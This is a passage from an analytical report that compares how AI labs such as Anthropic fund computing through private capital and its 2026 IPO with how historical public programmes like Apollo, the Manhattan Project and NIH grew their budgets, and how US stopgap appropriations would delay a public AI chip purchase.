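The size and timing of Anthropic's fundraising support this reading. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, about 21 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Its operations were already generating cash, so it did not need the money for that year's computing. Investors also watched sales closely. In early November, Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported that they were eagerly awaiting the October revenue figure, which Anthropic had left blank in its filing, to judge whether growth had recovered.

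But investors also pay for a lab's prospects. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion, more than nine times its 2025 revenue. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculates a "capital efficiency ratio" based on recurring revenue, and Anthropic's 0.37 is more than double OpenAI's 0.16. The two ratios would be much closer if investors funded labs only in proportion to their sales.

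The effects of sales and model quality are also hard to separate, because a better model attracts both customers and investors. Some of the capital would probably have arrived even if sales had grown more slowly. Some investors also had other motives. The May round included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also took part, according to an announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. These companies sell to Anthropic, so their investments help to pay for their own products.

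The evidence supports this reading best for sums in the tens of billions. Labs can raise a few billion dollars on reputation, but no lab has raised $50 billion without large sales or an older business behind it. A legislature might raise a public project's budget after seeing an impressive model, much as investors put in more money after a good sales quarter, but the legislators would have no share of future profits.

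### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

The market fall in autumn 2026 tested whether a lab could still raise money when investors turned against AI. AI shares fell sharply for two days after the US midterm elections on 3 November. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology-related companies, dropped 6.4% on 5 November alone and lost $2.3 trillion in value, a record for one day, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI抛售潮冲击Anthropic IPO，潜在估值预期下调至1.2万亿—1.3万亿美元* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The immediate cause was political, which showed that private funding for computing also depends on voters. Sceptics of current AI policy had gained power in Congress, and several states had approved moratoriums that could slow data-centre construction.

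Anthropic planned to start marketing its shares the following week. At the peak, in early October, investors had talked of a $2 trillion valuation. After a company briefing on its finances that month, potential investors told its banks $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and after the crash some were talking of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. On these figures, more of the decline came before the crash than from it. (The first step is uncertain, because Tully still gave $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion as the expected range in late October.)

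Reuters found that some investors doubted Anthropic could go ahead with its IPO in November. They wanted a bigger discount, partly because they knew the company had large commitments to meet. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk*, citing the Wall Street Journal, noted that Anthropic had been expected to raise up to $100 billion. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout* described a smaller or later sale as a real possibility. Investors might have taken a delay as a sign that the whole industry was in trouble.

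Anthropic set a low initial price for its IPO, then raised the price and the number of shares when demand proved strong. On 10 November it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth at most $64 billion, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and increased the offer to 980 million shares, worth $81.3 billion. That broke SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

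The banks then used an option to buy more shares, which took the public sale to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The company raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. In total it received $117.6 billion before fees, two weeks after the worst day of the crash.

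Anthropic could probably have charged more for its shares. They finished their first day at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, although the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

The crash left Anthropic's owners with a smaller share of the company than they would otherwise have kept. The company's first price range implied a valuation of about $1.02 trillion, so $83 a share implied between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion. Anthropic could have raised its $117.6 billion by selling a little under 8% of itself at a $1.5 trillion valuation, but had to sell nearly 11% at $1.1 trillion. Its computing budget did not shrink, whereas a US agency in a shutdown can't keep its funding by accepting worse terms.

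The result is weaker evidence of independent investors' confidence than the headline total suggests. Suppliers provided 22% of the money, and Google's part included sums it had already committed. Anthropic was also in a very strong position, because its sales were still growing and it had enough cash to wait if the offers were too low. A lab with falling sales and six months of cash would have had much less bargaining power, but the crash did not put any leading lab in that situation. Two weeks is also too short to show how labs would cope if the market stayed closed for a year or two.

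OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 adds little to this test, because it came before the crash. In June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that the company might wait for a $1 trillion valuation. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that in September chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year and called it an "ill-advised moment", citing the work needed on safety and alignment. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, likewise reported that markets weren't the reason. The June and September explanations differ, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more. Because of the delay, OpenAI had to raise its next funding privately, in a worse market.

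### If revenue stalled

The crash lowered share prices but did not affect sales. Anthropic's published figures are detailed enough for a rough calculation of what would happen if a lab's sales stopped growing while its commitments kept falling due.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. Its non-computing costs, excluding the donation charge, are about $22 billion a year. If both stayed flat, about $46 billion a year would remain for computing. Of the $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and another $381 billion by the end of 2030. The $381 billion comes to about $117 billion a year if spread evenly.

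Anthropic would have to take $25 billion from its savings in the first year and about $71 billion in each year after that. With only the $131 billion that it held before the share sale, it would run out of cash in the spring of 2029. The $117.6 billion from the sale would delay that until late 2030.

| Yearly sales after September 2026 | Cash runs out without the share sale | Cash runs out with the share sale |
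|---|---|---|
| Flat at $68 billion | Spring 2029 | Late 2030 |
| A quarter lower | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Half as high | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |

So Anthropic could survive a complete halt in growth for about four years without raising more money, which fits Amodei's account of planning for a low-growth scenario. It could last longer by using its credit line or its rights to end some contracts. But the calculation leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion of computing with no fixed price, and about $449 billion of commitments that fall due after 2030. If the bills rose steeply towards 2030 instead of staying level, the cash would last slightly longer but the final shortfall would come more suddenly.

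The stalled lab's computing would keep growing because it had already signed the contracts, with spending rising from about $40 billion a year in late 2026 to $117 billion by 2028. A public project whose budget grew by 10% a year would keep falling behind, as in the growth model, and could catch up only after the lab ran out of money. Long contracts therefore protect a lab's computing through a bad year, or even several, but leave the lab very little to cut when its money runs out.

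Nobody knows whether investors would support a lab through such a stall. Its shares would presumably fall well before its cash ran out. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it must grow revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Suppliers might agree to lower payments, since a bankrupt customer would pay them even less.

### The telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002

The closest precedent for a long drought is the collapse of the telecoms companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They borrowed heavily to build ahead of demand, and some of them relied on claims that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling roughly every year, which was very fast by normal standards but far too slow for the companies to repay their debts. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing, which had built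 a worldwide cable network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and the long-distance carrier WorldCom followed in July.

Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products and lost heavily when those customers failed. Anthropic's suppliers have taken on some of the same risk. Forlini puts potential financing at $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, and Dina notes that Broadcom sought to borrow $60 billion to fund its chips. But in AI, suppliers do more of the borrowing. Anthropic itself holds a great deal of cash, whereas Global Crossing had $12.4 billion of debt when it failed.

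The bust also shows how a public project might acquire computing cheaply. In 2003, ST Telemedia, a company owned by Singapore's state investment fund Temasek, bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million. A government with money to spend during an AI bust might find similar bargains, but it would have to act quickly, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, while fibre stays useful for decades.

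## How fast legislatures have raised budgets

Political scientists have collected data on thousands of yearly changes in programme budgets, and most were small increases. A few programmes grew as fast as today's AI labs, but none did so for long.

### Last year's budget as the starting point

In *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky studied 56 US agencies outside defence from 1947 to 1963. They found that last year's budget largely predicts this year's, a view that political scientists call incrementalism. Leaving out random variation, two equations described most agencies:

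request = β × last year's appropriation

appropriation = α × request

If an agency usually asks for 10% more than it got last year (β = 1.1) and Congress usually grants 97% of the request (α = 0.97), the budget grows by a factor of 1.067, or 6.7%, a year. This factor is b in the growth formula for a public AI project. *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) shows that budgets grow exponentially when Congress repeats such a rule every year. It finds three periods between 1791 and 2010 when US government spending followed the rule closely, with wars or economic collapse in between.

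According to *Policy Macropunctuations* (Jones, Baumgartner and True, 2002), incrementalists gave three reasons why budgets usually change in small steps: small mistakes are easier to reverse, everyone involved wants stable expectations, and US institutions with overlapping powers push people towards compromise. Davis and his colleagues knew that budgets sometimes changed abruptly, but they thought the causes lay outside the budget process.

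### Many tiny changes and a few enormous ones

Later researchers studied the abrupt changes. Jones, Baumgartner and True built a data set that divides the US budget since 1947 into about 60 lines, such as space flight and higher education. It can count the whole cost of a purchase in the year Congress approves it, even if payment takes ten years. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) reports that most yearly changes from 1947 to 2008 lay between a 5% cut and a 15% rise. Extreme changes were far more common than they would be in a normal distribution, or bell curve.

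An invented example of 100 budget lines shows the difference. In one year, 97 lines rise by 3%, one falls by 40%, one doubles and one grows by 150%. The average change is a 5% rise, and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the changes spread) is 18 percentage points. The table compares these lines with a normal distribution that has the same average and standard deviation.

| Change in one year | Invented budget | Normal distribution |
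|---|---|---|
| Cut | 1 line | 39 lines |
| Rise of up to 10% | 97 lines | 22 lines |
| Rise of 10% to 50% | None | 38 lines |
| Rise of 50% to 100% | None | Fewer than 1 line |
| Doubling or more | 2 lines | Practically none |

The real US data have this shape. *Are All Budgets Punctuated?* (2006), a memo to Baumgartner and Jones, gives a median rise of 3.2% and an average of 11.3% across 3,109 yearly changes. The five largest rises range from 683% to 972%, although the memo excludes anything above tenfold. The smallest of the five is 11 standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen in a normal distribution.

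*Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending* (Breunig, Koski and Mortensen, 2009) compared yearly changes in the share of the total budget going to each of 60 US budget lines from 1947 to 2006 and 26 Danish lines from 1971 to 2003. In both countries, small changes were three times as common as in a normal distribution, and rises of 50% or more were also unusually common. Defence and agriculture had more abrupt changes than health and education. A public AI project might therefore be more likely to get a very large increase inside a defence ministry, but also more likely to be cut deeply.

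Jones and Baumgartner attribute the pattern to limited attention. Politicians can deal with only a few issues at once, so most budgets stay close to the previous year's until a crisis or a new idea forces someone to reconsider them. Denmark's parliamentary system produces much the same pattern as the US system, so the peculiarities of Congress probably aren't the main cause.

These data are a poor guide to the odds of a rise larger than any on record. Some researchers have tried to fit the biggest changes to a power law, a simple formula that would give those odds. But Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the usual plots can mislead.

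### How often a budget line doubles

Doublings are rare in national budgets when the lines are broad. The memo gives these figures for seven countries, where a rise of 100% is a doubling:

| Budget | Yearly changes | Median change | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,109 | 3.2% | 972% |
| France, by programme | 1,050 | 2.2% | 663% |
| Germany | 982 | 0.8% | 632% |
| Denmark | 832 | 1.8% | 276% |
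| United Kingdom | 266 | 1.5% | 48% |
| Belgium | 229 | 1.5% | 793% |
| Canada | 156 | 0.2% | 66% |

No British or Canadian budget line doubled. At least five of the 832 Danish changes (0.6%) were doublings. The memo lists only the five largest rises for each country, so the true Danish rate may be higher, and the US rate is unclear. Total federal spending, the broadest line, rose by more than 150% in five of 197 years, by Baumgartner's count. The biggest shifts at that level seem to come from wars.

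Narrow budget lines change much more. *Incrementalism in Appropriations* uses a more detailed US database, in which more than a fifth of changes exceed 50% in most years and nearly half exceed 10%. A $50 million AI programme could therefore double fairly easily. But matching the roughly $25 billion that OpenAI may spend on research computing in 2026 would take more than NASA's budget, and budgets of that size rarely double.

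U.S. defence procurement, a large budget line, grew quickly in the early 1980s. According to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*, it rose from $35.3 billion in 1980 to $48.0 billion in 1981 and $64.5 billion in 1982. Those are increases of 36% and 34%, before adjusting for inflation, which was high.

### How often the growth continues

Segal and Baumgartner's *How budgets change* (2024) examined 3,699 yearly changes in US budgets from 1947 to 2014, adjusted for inflation. About 65% of the changes belonged to trends, defined as at least four years of movement in one direction. A one-year reversal did not end a trend if the next year more than made up for it.

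In periods when a programme's budget was growing, the median yearly rise was 6.8% after adjusting for inflation. Adding 3% inflation gives about 10%, the rate used in the growth model for a public project. That rate is therefore typical of a programme that Congress was already expanding.

Six of the 202 growing trends produced half of the total growth. The table shows how much each grew after inflation and when it at least doubled in a single year.

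| Budget line | Period | Total growth | Years of doubling or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing assistance | 1954–1975 | 450-fold | Including 1974 and 1975 |
| Medicare (health insurance, mainly for older people) | 1966–2014 | 101-fold | 1967 |
| Community development | 1964–1973 | 96-fold | 1965 and 1970 |
| Space flight | 1955–1965 | 76-fold | 1959 |
| Social services | 1951–1967 | 69-fold | 1965 |
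| Social Security (public pensions) | 1947–2008 | 61-fold | None |

Even among these record-setting programmes, only housing assistance clearly doubled two years running, partly because of how the budget counted it. In 1974 Congress created rent subsidies under contracts that could last for decades, and the budget counted the promised payments up front. Medicare took 48 years to grow about 100-fold, while Anthropic's computing costs grew about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, if that quarter's spending is annualised.

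Foreign aid ranked just below the top six in total growth but grew faster than most of them. The budget line for international development and humanitarian assistance rose from $211 million in 1949 to $12.7 billion in 1953, in 2009 dollars. It more than doubled in two of those four years, then fell by 46% in 1954. So Congress has raised a budget line at the growth rate of an AI lab for four years, though from a very small base and in the early Cold War.

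Segal and Baumgartner also cite research on whether large budget changes repeat. Robinson and colleagues found that a programme is more likely to have a large change if it had one recently. But in a study of more than 1,000 Texas school districts, Flink and Robinson found that many large changes were immediately followed by a change in the opposite direction.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew faster than any other science project in US history. A government committee approved $6,000 for early uranium research in late 1939. President Roosevelt approved an $85 million plan in June 1942 and a further $500 million in December. By the end of 1945, the project had cost about $2 billion. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts its peak at 0.4% of US GDP, which implies roughly $0.9 billion in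 the peak year, or nearly half the total.

Secrecy and war made the Manhattan Project's fast budget growth possible. The Army hid much of the money in broad budget accounts, and most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed three House leaders, who agreed to get the money approved without explaining its purpose to their colleagues. A joint project of several democracies could hardly raise money this way in peacetime.

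Spending fell after the war, then rose again after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and the Korean War began in 1950. By 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the project, was receiving more in one year than the whole wartime effort had cost, even after adjusting for inflation.

### Apollo

The Moon programme is the best public evidence of how long Congress will keep nearly doubling a budget. These are Segal and Baumgartner's figures for space flight, in 2009 dollars:

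| Fiscal year | Budget | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | $0.7 billion | 46% |
| 1959 | $1.8 billion | 157% |
| 1960 | $3.0 billion | 69% |
| 1961 | $5.5 billion | 81% |
| 1962 | $10.2 billion | 87% |
| 1963 | $20.3 billion | 99% |
| 1964 | $27.9 billion | 37% |
| 1965 | $28.2 billion | 1% |

From 1958 to 1963, the budget grew 29-fold, or 97% a year on average. A public AI project whose budget grew that fast would almost keep pace for five years with a rival that doubled its spending annually. The Soviet Union's launches of the first satellite in October 1957 and the first human into space in April 1961 helped win votes for the increases. President Kennedy also gave Congress a definite goal, a Moon landing before 1970, and told it in May 1961 that this would cost an extra $7 billion to $9 billion over five years.

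NASA's spending peaked at $5.9 billion in nominal dollars in fiscal 1966, a year after its budget peaked, because payments lag behind appropriations. Berg and Ho put the peak at about 0.8% of GDP. The decline began three years before the first Moon landing, as the Vietnam War and new social programmes competed for money. By 1975 the space flight budget was 66% below its 1966 level after adjusting for inflation.

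Apollo needed less money once engineers had built the rockets and launch sites, but a public project could not keep building new AI models if its budget fell in the same way.

### The National Institutes of Health and Operation Warp Speed

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US government medical research, grew quickly without the pressure of a war or a rival. Congress raised its budget by 14% to 16% every year, from $13.7 billion in fiscal 1998 to $27.1 billion in fiscal 2003, about 0.24% of GDP. Both parties supported the doubling, and the government had budget surpluses for much of the period.

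NIH's budget grew slowly in this period by the standards of AI, though scientists often recall it as the golden age of research funding. After three years in the growth model, a public project whose budget grew at NIH's average of 14.6% a year would be spending 19% as much as a rival that doubled its spending every year, instead of 17%.

After 2003, NIH's budget rose by 1% to 3% in most years, and inflation in research costs reduced its purchasing power by about a fifth over the following decade. Universities had hired researchers and put up buildings during the boom, so more scientists competed for money that had stopped growing in real terms. The share of applications that won a grant fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

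Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines, was funded within months. It began in May 2020 with almost $10 billion that Congress had provided for this work in emergency laws. By the end of the year, officials had raised the total to about $18 billion, partly by moving money from other emergency accounts. That was less than 0.1% of GDP and a small part of the government's pandemic response. The Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Budget Authority by Subfunction* notes that COVID-19 increased the spending Congress votes on each year, but increased mandatory spending, such as benefits, by more.

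Warp Speed had no previous budget, so a yearly growth rate would be meaningless. It also had a clear task that manufacturers could finish. Once vaccines were widely available, the urgency faded. In March 2022 Congress did not approve the $22.5 billion in further COVID-19 funding that the White House had requested, although the pandemic was not over.

### What Apollo's share of the economy would buy

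Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 what an AI project could do with the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's peak share of GDP. Those shares would have been about $122 billion and $244 billion a year, respectively. They assumed ample political support and looked mainly at physical limits, such as chips and electricity.

In their first calculation, a project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip provides 22 billion operations per second per dollar, and they assume this improves by 30% a year. The project then runs all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the speed. This gives a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

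A second calculation assumes the project gets most of the Nvidia chips that all US buyers together would be likely to own. That would be equivalent to about 27 million H100s, enough for a run of 3 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho's final estimate is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 used and two years ahead of the trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, which Berg and Ho think the government could supply by giving the project priority at new and existing power plants.

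A project that began in January 2027 would gain less from the money. If US GDP is about $32 trillion, Apollo's share of GDP would now be $256 billion a year. Eighteen months of better chips would raise the first estimate to about 1.8 × 10^29 operations, but the run would not happen until the end of 2029. An earlier Epoch AI report considered whether ordinary growth of fourfold a year could reach 3 × 10^29 by the end of the decade. If the labs stay on that path, the project would lose its two-year lead.

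Alphabet and Meta's combined capital spending plans for 2026 exceed the budget an Apollo-sized AI project would have, though not all of that money is for AI. OpenAI's computing budget is still far smaller, but it would pass $256 billion in 2028 if it tripled every year, or in 2029 if it doubled every year.

Berg and Ho also assume that the project gets its peak budget from the first year, whereas Apollo took several years to reach its peak. If the project's budget instead grew as space flight's did from 1962 to 1964, it would get 36%, 72% and 99% of the peak in its first three years. That would cut its computing by about a quarter. Later money buys better chips, which limits the loss.

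The power to take over private chips could matter more than the budget. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling existing US computing under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much computing, even without extra power plants. Congress would have to change who controls the chips, and the owners would presumably want compensation.

### Could a frightened government spend more?

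A government could spend more than at past peaks if it thought AI would decide a war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that fear of China would push the US government towards a Manhattan Project for AI around 2026 or 2027. Berg and Ho note that a commission advising Congress on China had already made such a project its top recommendation in November 2024.

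The Second World War shows how far a government can raise its budget. US federal receipts rose from 7% of GDP in 1941 to more than 20% in 1945, according to Jones and colleagues. That increase was about 16 times Apollo's peak share of GDP. With that much money, the supply of chips would limit a project long before funding did.

But the higher spending might not last. Space flight, foreign aid and Warp Speed all lost funding after their budgets rose rapidly, and NIH's budget stopped growing. Congress can also take back money before an agency spends it. The Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Budget Authority by Subfunction* (2017) gives two examples, President Carter's synthetic fuels programme and President Obama's high-speed rail plans. The government never spent most of the funding for either.

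The historical evidence is mixed. Jones and colleagues found that total federal spending never returned to its pre-war level after a major war, mostly because domestic programmes kept their gains. The Atomic Energy Commission also received a second, larger budget increase when a new threat appeared. An AI project might similarly keep its support if rivals' new models kept alarming legislators.

Even so, the sums would soon exceed the precedents. If OpenAI's research computing kept tripling every year, matching it would take $225 billion in the third year, just below what Apollo's peak share of the economy would equal today, and $675 billion in the fourth. Legislators would have to fear a rival enough to approve a larger sum every year.

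## What stopgap budgets and shutdowns do to science and computing

Even when Congress agrees to raise a budget, the money usually arrives late. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has passed all its regular appropriations bills by the start of the fiscal year only four times, most recently for fiscal 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026).

### Stopgaps and lapses since 1977

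Agencies have spent an average of 118 days a year on stopgaps, ranging from 21 days in fiscal 1999 to 216 in fiscal 2017. In nine of the 28 fiscal years from 1998 to 2025, at least part of the government was still waiting for its full-year funding in March, according to dates compiled by the Congressional Research Service. For fiscal 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025, Congress ended the wait with a stopgap that lasted the rest of the year.

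Stopgap budgets covered 43% of the average year from 2013 to 2027, up from about a third from 1998 to 2012, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Continuing Resolutions Were Designed to Be Stopgap Measures*.

Funding lapses are much rarer. There have been 23 since fiscal 1977, and about half lasted three days or less. During the early lapses, agencies mostly kept working and Congress approved their spending afterwards. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti ended this practice in 1980 and 1981 by concluding in two legal opinions that the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to employ staff or sign contracts during a lapse. The table lists every lapse since 1995. The Congressional Research Service counts only full days without funding, so the 2025 shutdown, usually described as lasting 43 days, appears as 42 days.

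| Lapse began | Full days | Did NSF and NASA lose funding? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | 5 | Yes |
| December 1995 | 21 | Yes |
| October 2013 | 16 | Yes |
| January 2018 | 2 | Yes |
| December 2018 | 34 | Yes |
| October 2025 | 42 | Yes |
| January 2026 | 3 | No |
| February 2026 | 75 | No |

NSF and NASA therefore went without new funding for a total of 120 days over 31 fiscal years, or about 1% of the time. Stopgaps probably matter more than shutdowns to a project that runs for many years, though shutdowns get more attention.

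The 2025 shutdown ended on 12 November, when Congress passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and a stopgap for everything else. The stopgap ran out on 30 January 2026, but NSF, NASA and the Energy Department had their full-year funding by then, so the short second lapse that followed did not affect them. The third lapse affected only the Department of Homeland Security. It ended for most of the department on 30 April and for the Border Patrol and the immigration enforcement agency ICE on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations*.

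Leaders of both parties began work on the fiscal 2027 stopgap in July 2026 because they wanted to avoid another long shutdown. The House passed a first version 220 to 205. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* reports that the Senate rewrote the bill and passed it 90 to 6, and that the House accepted the new text 370 to 48. President Trump signed it on 2 September, and it runs to 11 December.

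Congress had still not finished the regular bills at the end of November. Trapnell reports that four senators wanted any further stopgap to bar spending on the war with Iran. A dispute like this could hold up an AI project's funding even if nobody in Congress objected to the project.

### How a stopgap slows purchases

Under a stopgap, OMB gives each agency a share of last year's budget in proportion to the days covered, or less if the agency normally spends little at that time of year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Spending Under an Interim Continuing Resolution* (2019) explains. The current stopgap also limits agencies to the smallest funding action that will keep existing work going, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026).

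The limit applies to each account separately, which causes trouble when a programme moves from design to purchase. For fiscal 2020, the Air Force wanted to cut research on a new rescue helicopter from $446 million to $247 million and raise spending on buying it from $660 million to $884 million, which would hardly have changed the total. A stopgap would have left the programme with almost $200 million too much for research and over $200 million too little for purchases, and it could not have moved the money without Congress's permission. A computing programme would have the same problem if it designed a data centre one year and bought its chips the next.

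Most of the evidence on the harm stopgap budgets do comes from the Defense Department, and much of it consists of officials' own accounts, with no comparison group. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) surveyed 74 acquisition programmes about fiscal 2022 to 2024. Of these, 36 reported effects on their schedules, such as delayed contracts, and 22 reported effects on their finances, including 17 that reported both. The other 33 reported little or no effect. GAO warns that its sample does not represent the department as a whole.

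Officials also gave GAO examples of higher costs. At Joint Base San Antonio in Texas, they estimated a maintenance contract at $579,000, put it off because of a stopgap and later received a quote of $1,445,000. The Marine Corps split its yearly order for amphibious vehicles into smaller ones and lost bulk discounts. It also paid $17.7 million more because exchange rates had moved by the time it ordered, although they could equally have moved in its favour. Managers of the F-35 fighter programme estimated that their financial staff spend a fifth of their time adjusting budgets to stopgaps.

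GAO's figures on the timing of contracts are stronger evidence because they come from spending records. By the end of April, the Air Force had committed an average of 44.5% of the money in each equipment budget line in years when the stopgap lasted about three months or less, and 29.9% in years when it lasted longer. Much of the difference disappeared by September. Across the whole department, agencies had committed 74% of their procurement money by the end of years with short stopgaps and 67% by the end of years with long ones. Procurement money lasts three years, so neither figure should be close to 100%. Long stopgaps therefore seem to delay purchases more than they prevent them, though GAO cautions that it could not fully separate the effect of stopgaps from other differences between the years.

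Two other studies found less harm. One, by the think tank RAND, examined 151 contract awards for relatively prominent weapons programmes from fiscal 2013 to 2015, comparing awards planned for a stopgap period with awards made after the full-year law. It found no statistically significant difference in how often awards were late, how late they were or how much unit costs rose. RAND then compared the 151 awards with 48 from fiscal 1999, when the stopgap lasted only three weeks. Awards were late about as often in both periods. Delays were longer in 2013–2015, but costs rose more in 1999. RAND said its analysis was too limited to rule out harm.

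GAO reported in 2021 that it had found no case of a stopgap budget keeping a major weapons programme from entering production or speeding up production, according to Nextgov's *How the Pentagon copes with funding hiccups* (2021). GAO officials later wrote in The Hill that they had analysed all 254 reports on such programmes that the armed services sent Congress for fiscal 2017 to 2019. They rejected the suggestion that their findings showed stopgaps to be harmless.

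One reason for these results is that managers expect stopgaps. The Pentagon's acquisition school teaches students to treat late budgets as the norm, and many managers schedule their contracts for the spring. RAND's main comparison would not capture this delay, because a contract planned for April and signed in April counts as on time even if the manager would have preferred October.

Official cost estimates can be weak too. In 2017 the Secretary of the Navy said stopgaps had cost the Navy about $4 billion since 2011. When the Congressional Research Service asked how the Navy had calculated this, the Navy sent a paper in which it multiplied an assumed cost of $26,000 per contract by 100,000 contracts. The Navy did not justify its assumptions, which give a cost of $2.6 billion a year, or roughly $16 billion over six years, four times the Secretary's total.

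The effects may also depend on what an agency buys. Brien's *Measuring the Effects of Federal Budget Dysfunction* examined Marine Corps purchase orders from 2016 to 2019 and found that stopgaps mainly affected services and had less effect on goods. This suggests that stopgaps may disrupt a project that buys chips less than one that rents computing from a cloud company.

Civilian agencies seem to cope as well. GAO's *Federal Budget* covers programmes at the departments of Agriculture, Education, and Health and Human Services, where officials described slower hiring and more paperwork but no major disruption to services. Government contracting as a whole also continues. In years when stopgaps lasted more than 150 days, agencies spent 40% of their contract money during them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Long-Term Stopgap Funding Reined in 40% of Federal Procurement* (2024). That is only slightly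 slower than usual, since 150 days is 41% of a year.

These studies mostly describe organisations that do similar work each year, so funding at last year's rate is nearly enough for them. None of the studies focused on AI chips or on a budget meant to double every year.

### A chip order planned for October

A hypothetical computing programme shows what happens when last year's rate is far too low. It had $600 million in fiscal 2026 and spent $400 million on running costs and $200 million on chips. Both chambers support $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027, including $800 million for chips. The programme wants to sign the chip contract on 15 October 2026.

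The fiscal year begins on a stopgap, so the programme cannot sign its planned chip order. From 1 October to 11 December, OMB releases at most $118 million. Running costs use $79 million of that, which leaves at most $39 million for chips. Congress then extends the stopgap to 31 March, and by that date the programme could have ordered about $100 million of chips, an eighth of what it planned. That figure might be too high if the programme signed its previous chip order in spring, because OMB could then release less money over the winter.

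Suppose Congress passes the full-year law on 31 March. OMB has up to 30 days to release the money, so the programme signs at the start of May, six and a half months late. If the supplier needs nine months to deliver, the chips arrive in early 2028 instead of July 2027. The supplier may also have raised its price or given the programme's place in the queue to another customer. If the programme has already rented a data hall for the chips, it pays for half a year of empty space.

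The one benefit of the delay is that the programme's $800 million buys 15% more computing, based on Epoch AI's estimate that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. But a rival that doubles its spending every year raises its spending by 46% over the same period.

A company can usually pay to avoid a wait like this, as Anthropic did when it rented extra computing at short notice in the third quarter of 2026.

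### Reserves and exceptions

Money left from earlier years is the most useful protection, because agencies can sometimes use it to begin new work during a stopgap. Defense research money, for example, lasts two years. *Continuing Costs* (2021), a study of federal contracting, found that stopgaps had less effect on agencies that had carried money over or had funding outside the annual votes.

A reserve protects a fast-growing project less than a stable one. If the hypothetical programme had saved half of its 2026 chip budget, it would have $100 million. That would pay for six months of purchases at the 2026 rate, but only an eighth of the new order.

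Congress can also grant an exception, called an anomaly. According to GAO, OMB generally reserves anomalies for programmes that would otherwise shut down, deteriorate badly or face very serious practical problems. In fiscal 2017, one anomaly funded a new class of submarine at a yearly rate of $773 million, and another let the Air Force buy 15 tanker aircraft a year, up from 12. The next year the Pentagon listed about 75 programmes that the ban on new starts would delay and nearly 40 that limits on production would affect, but the first stopgap included no anomaly for any of them. Too many anomalies also make a stopgap easier to live with, which gives Congress less reason to finish the full-year budget.

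A project with the President's support would have a better chance. The White House has asked for extra money for its Golden Dome missile defence programme in the next stopgap, and it could do the same for an AI project. The full-year stopgap for fiscal 2025 was also less restrictive than usual, since it let the Defense Department start many new programmes that a committee in either chamber had included in its bill.

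The table shows how these protections would change the chip order.

| Situation | When the programme can order |
|---|---|
| It bought chips last year | At most $100 million by March, the rest in May |
| It has never bought chips | Nothing until May |
| It has $800 million of no-year money for chips | October |
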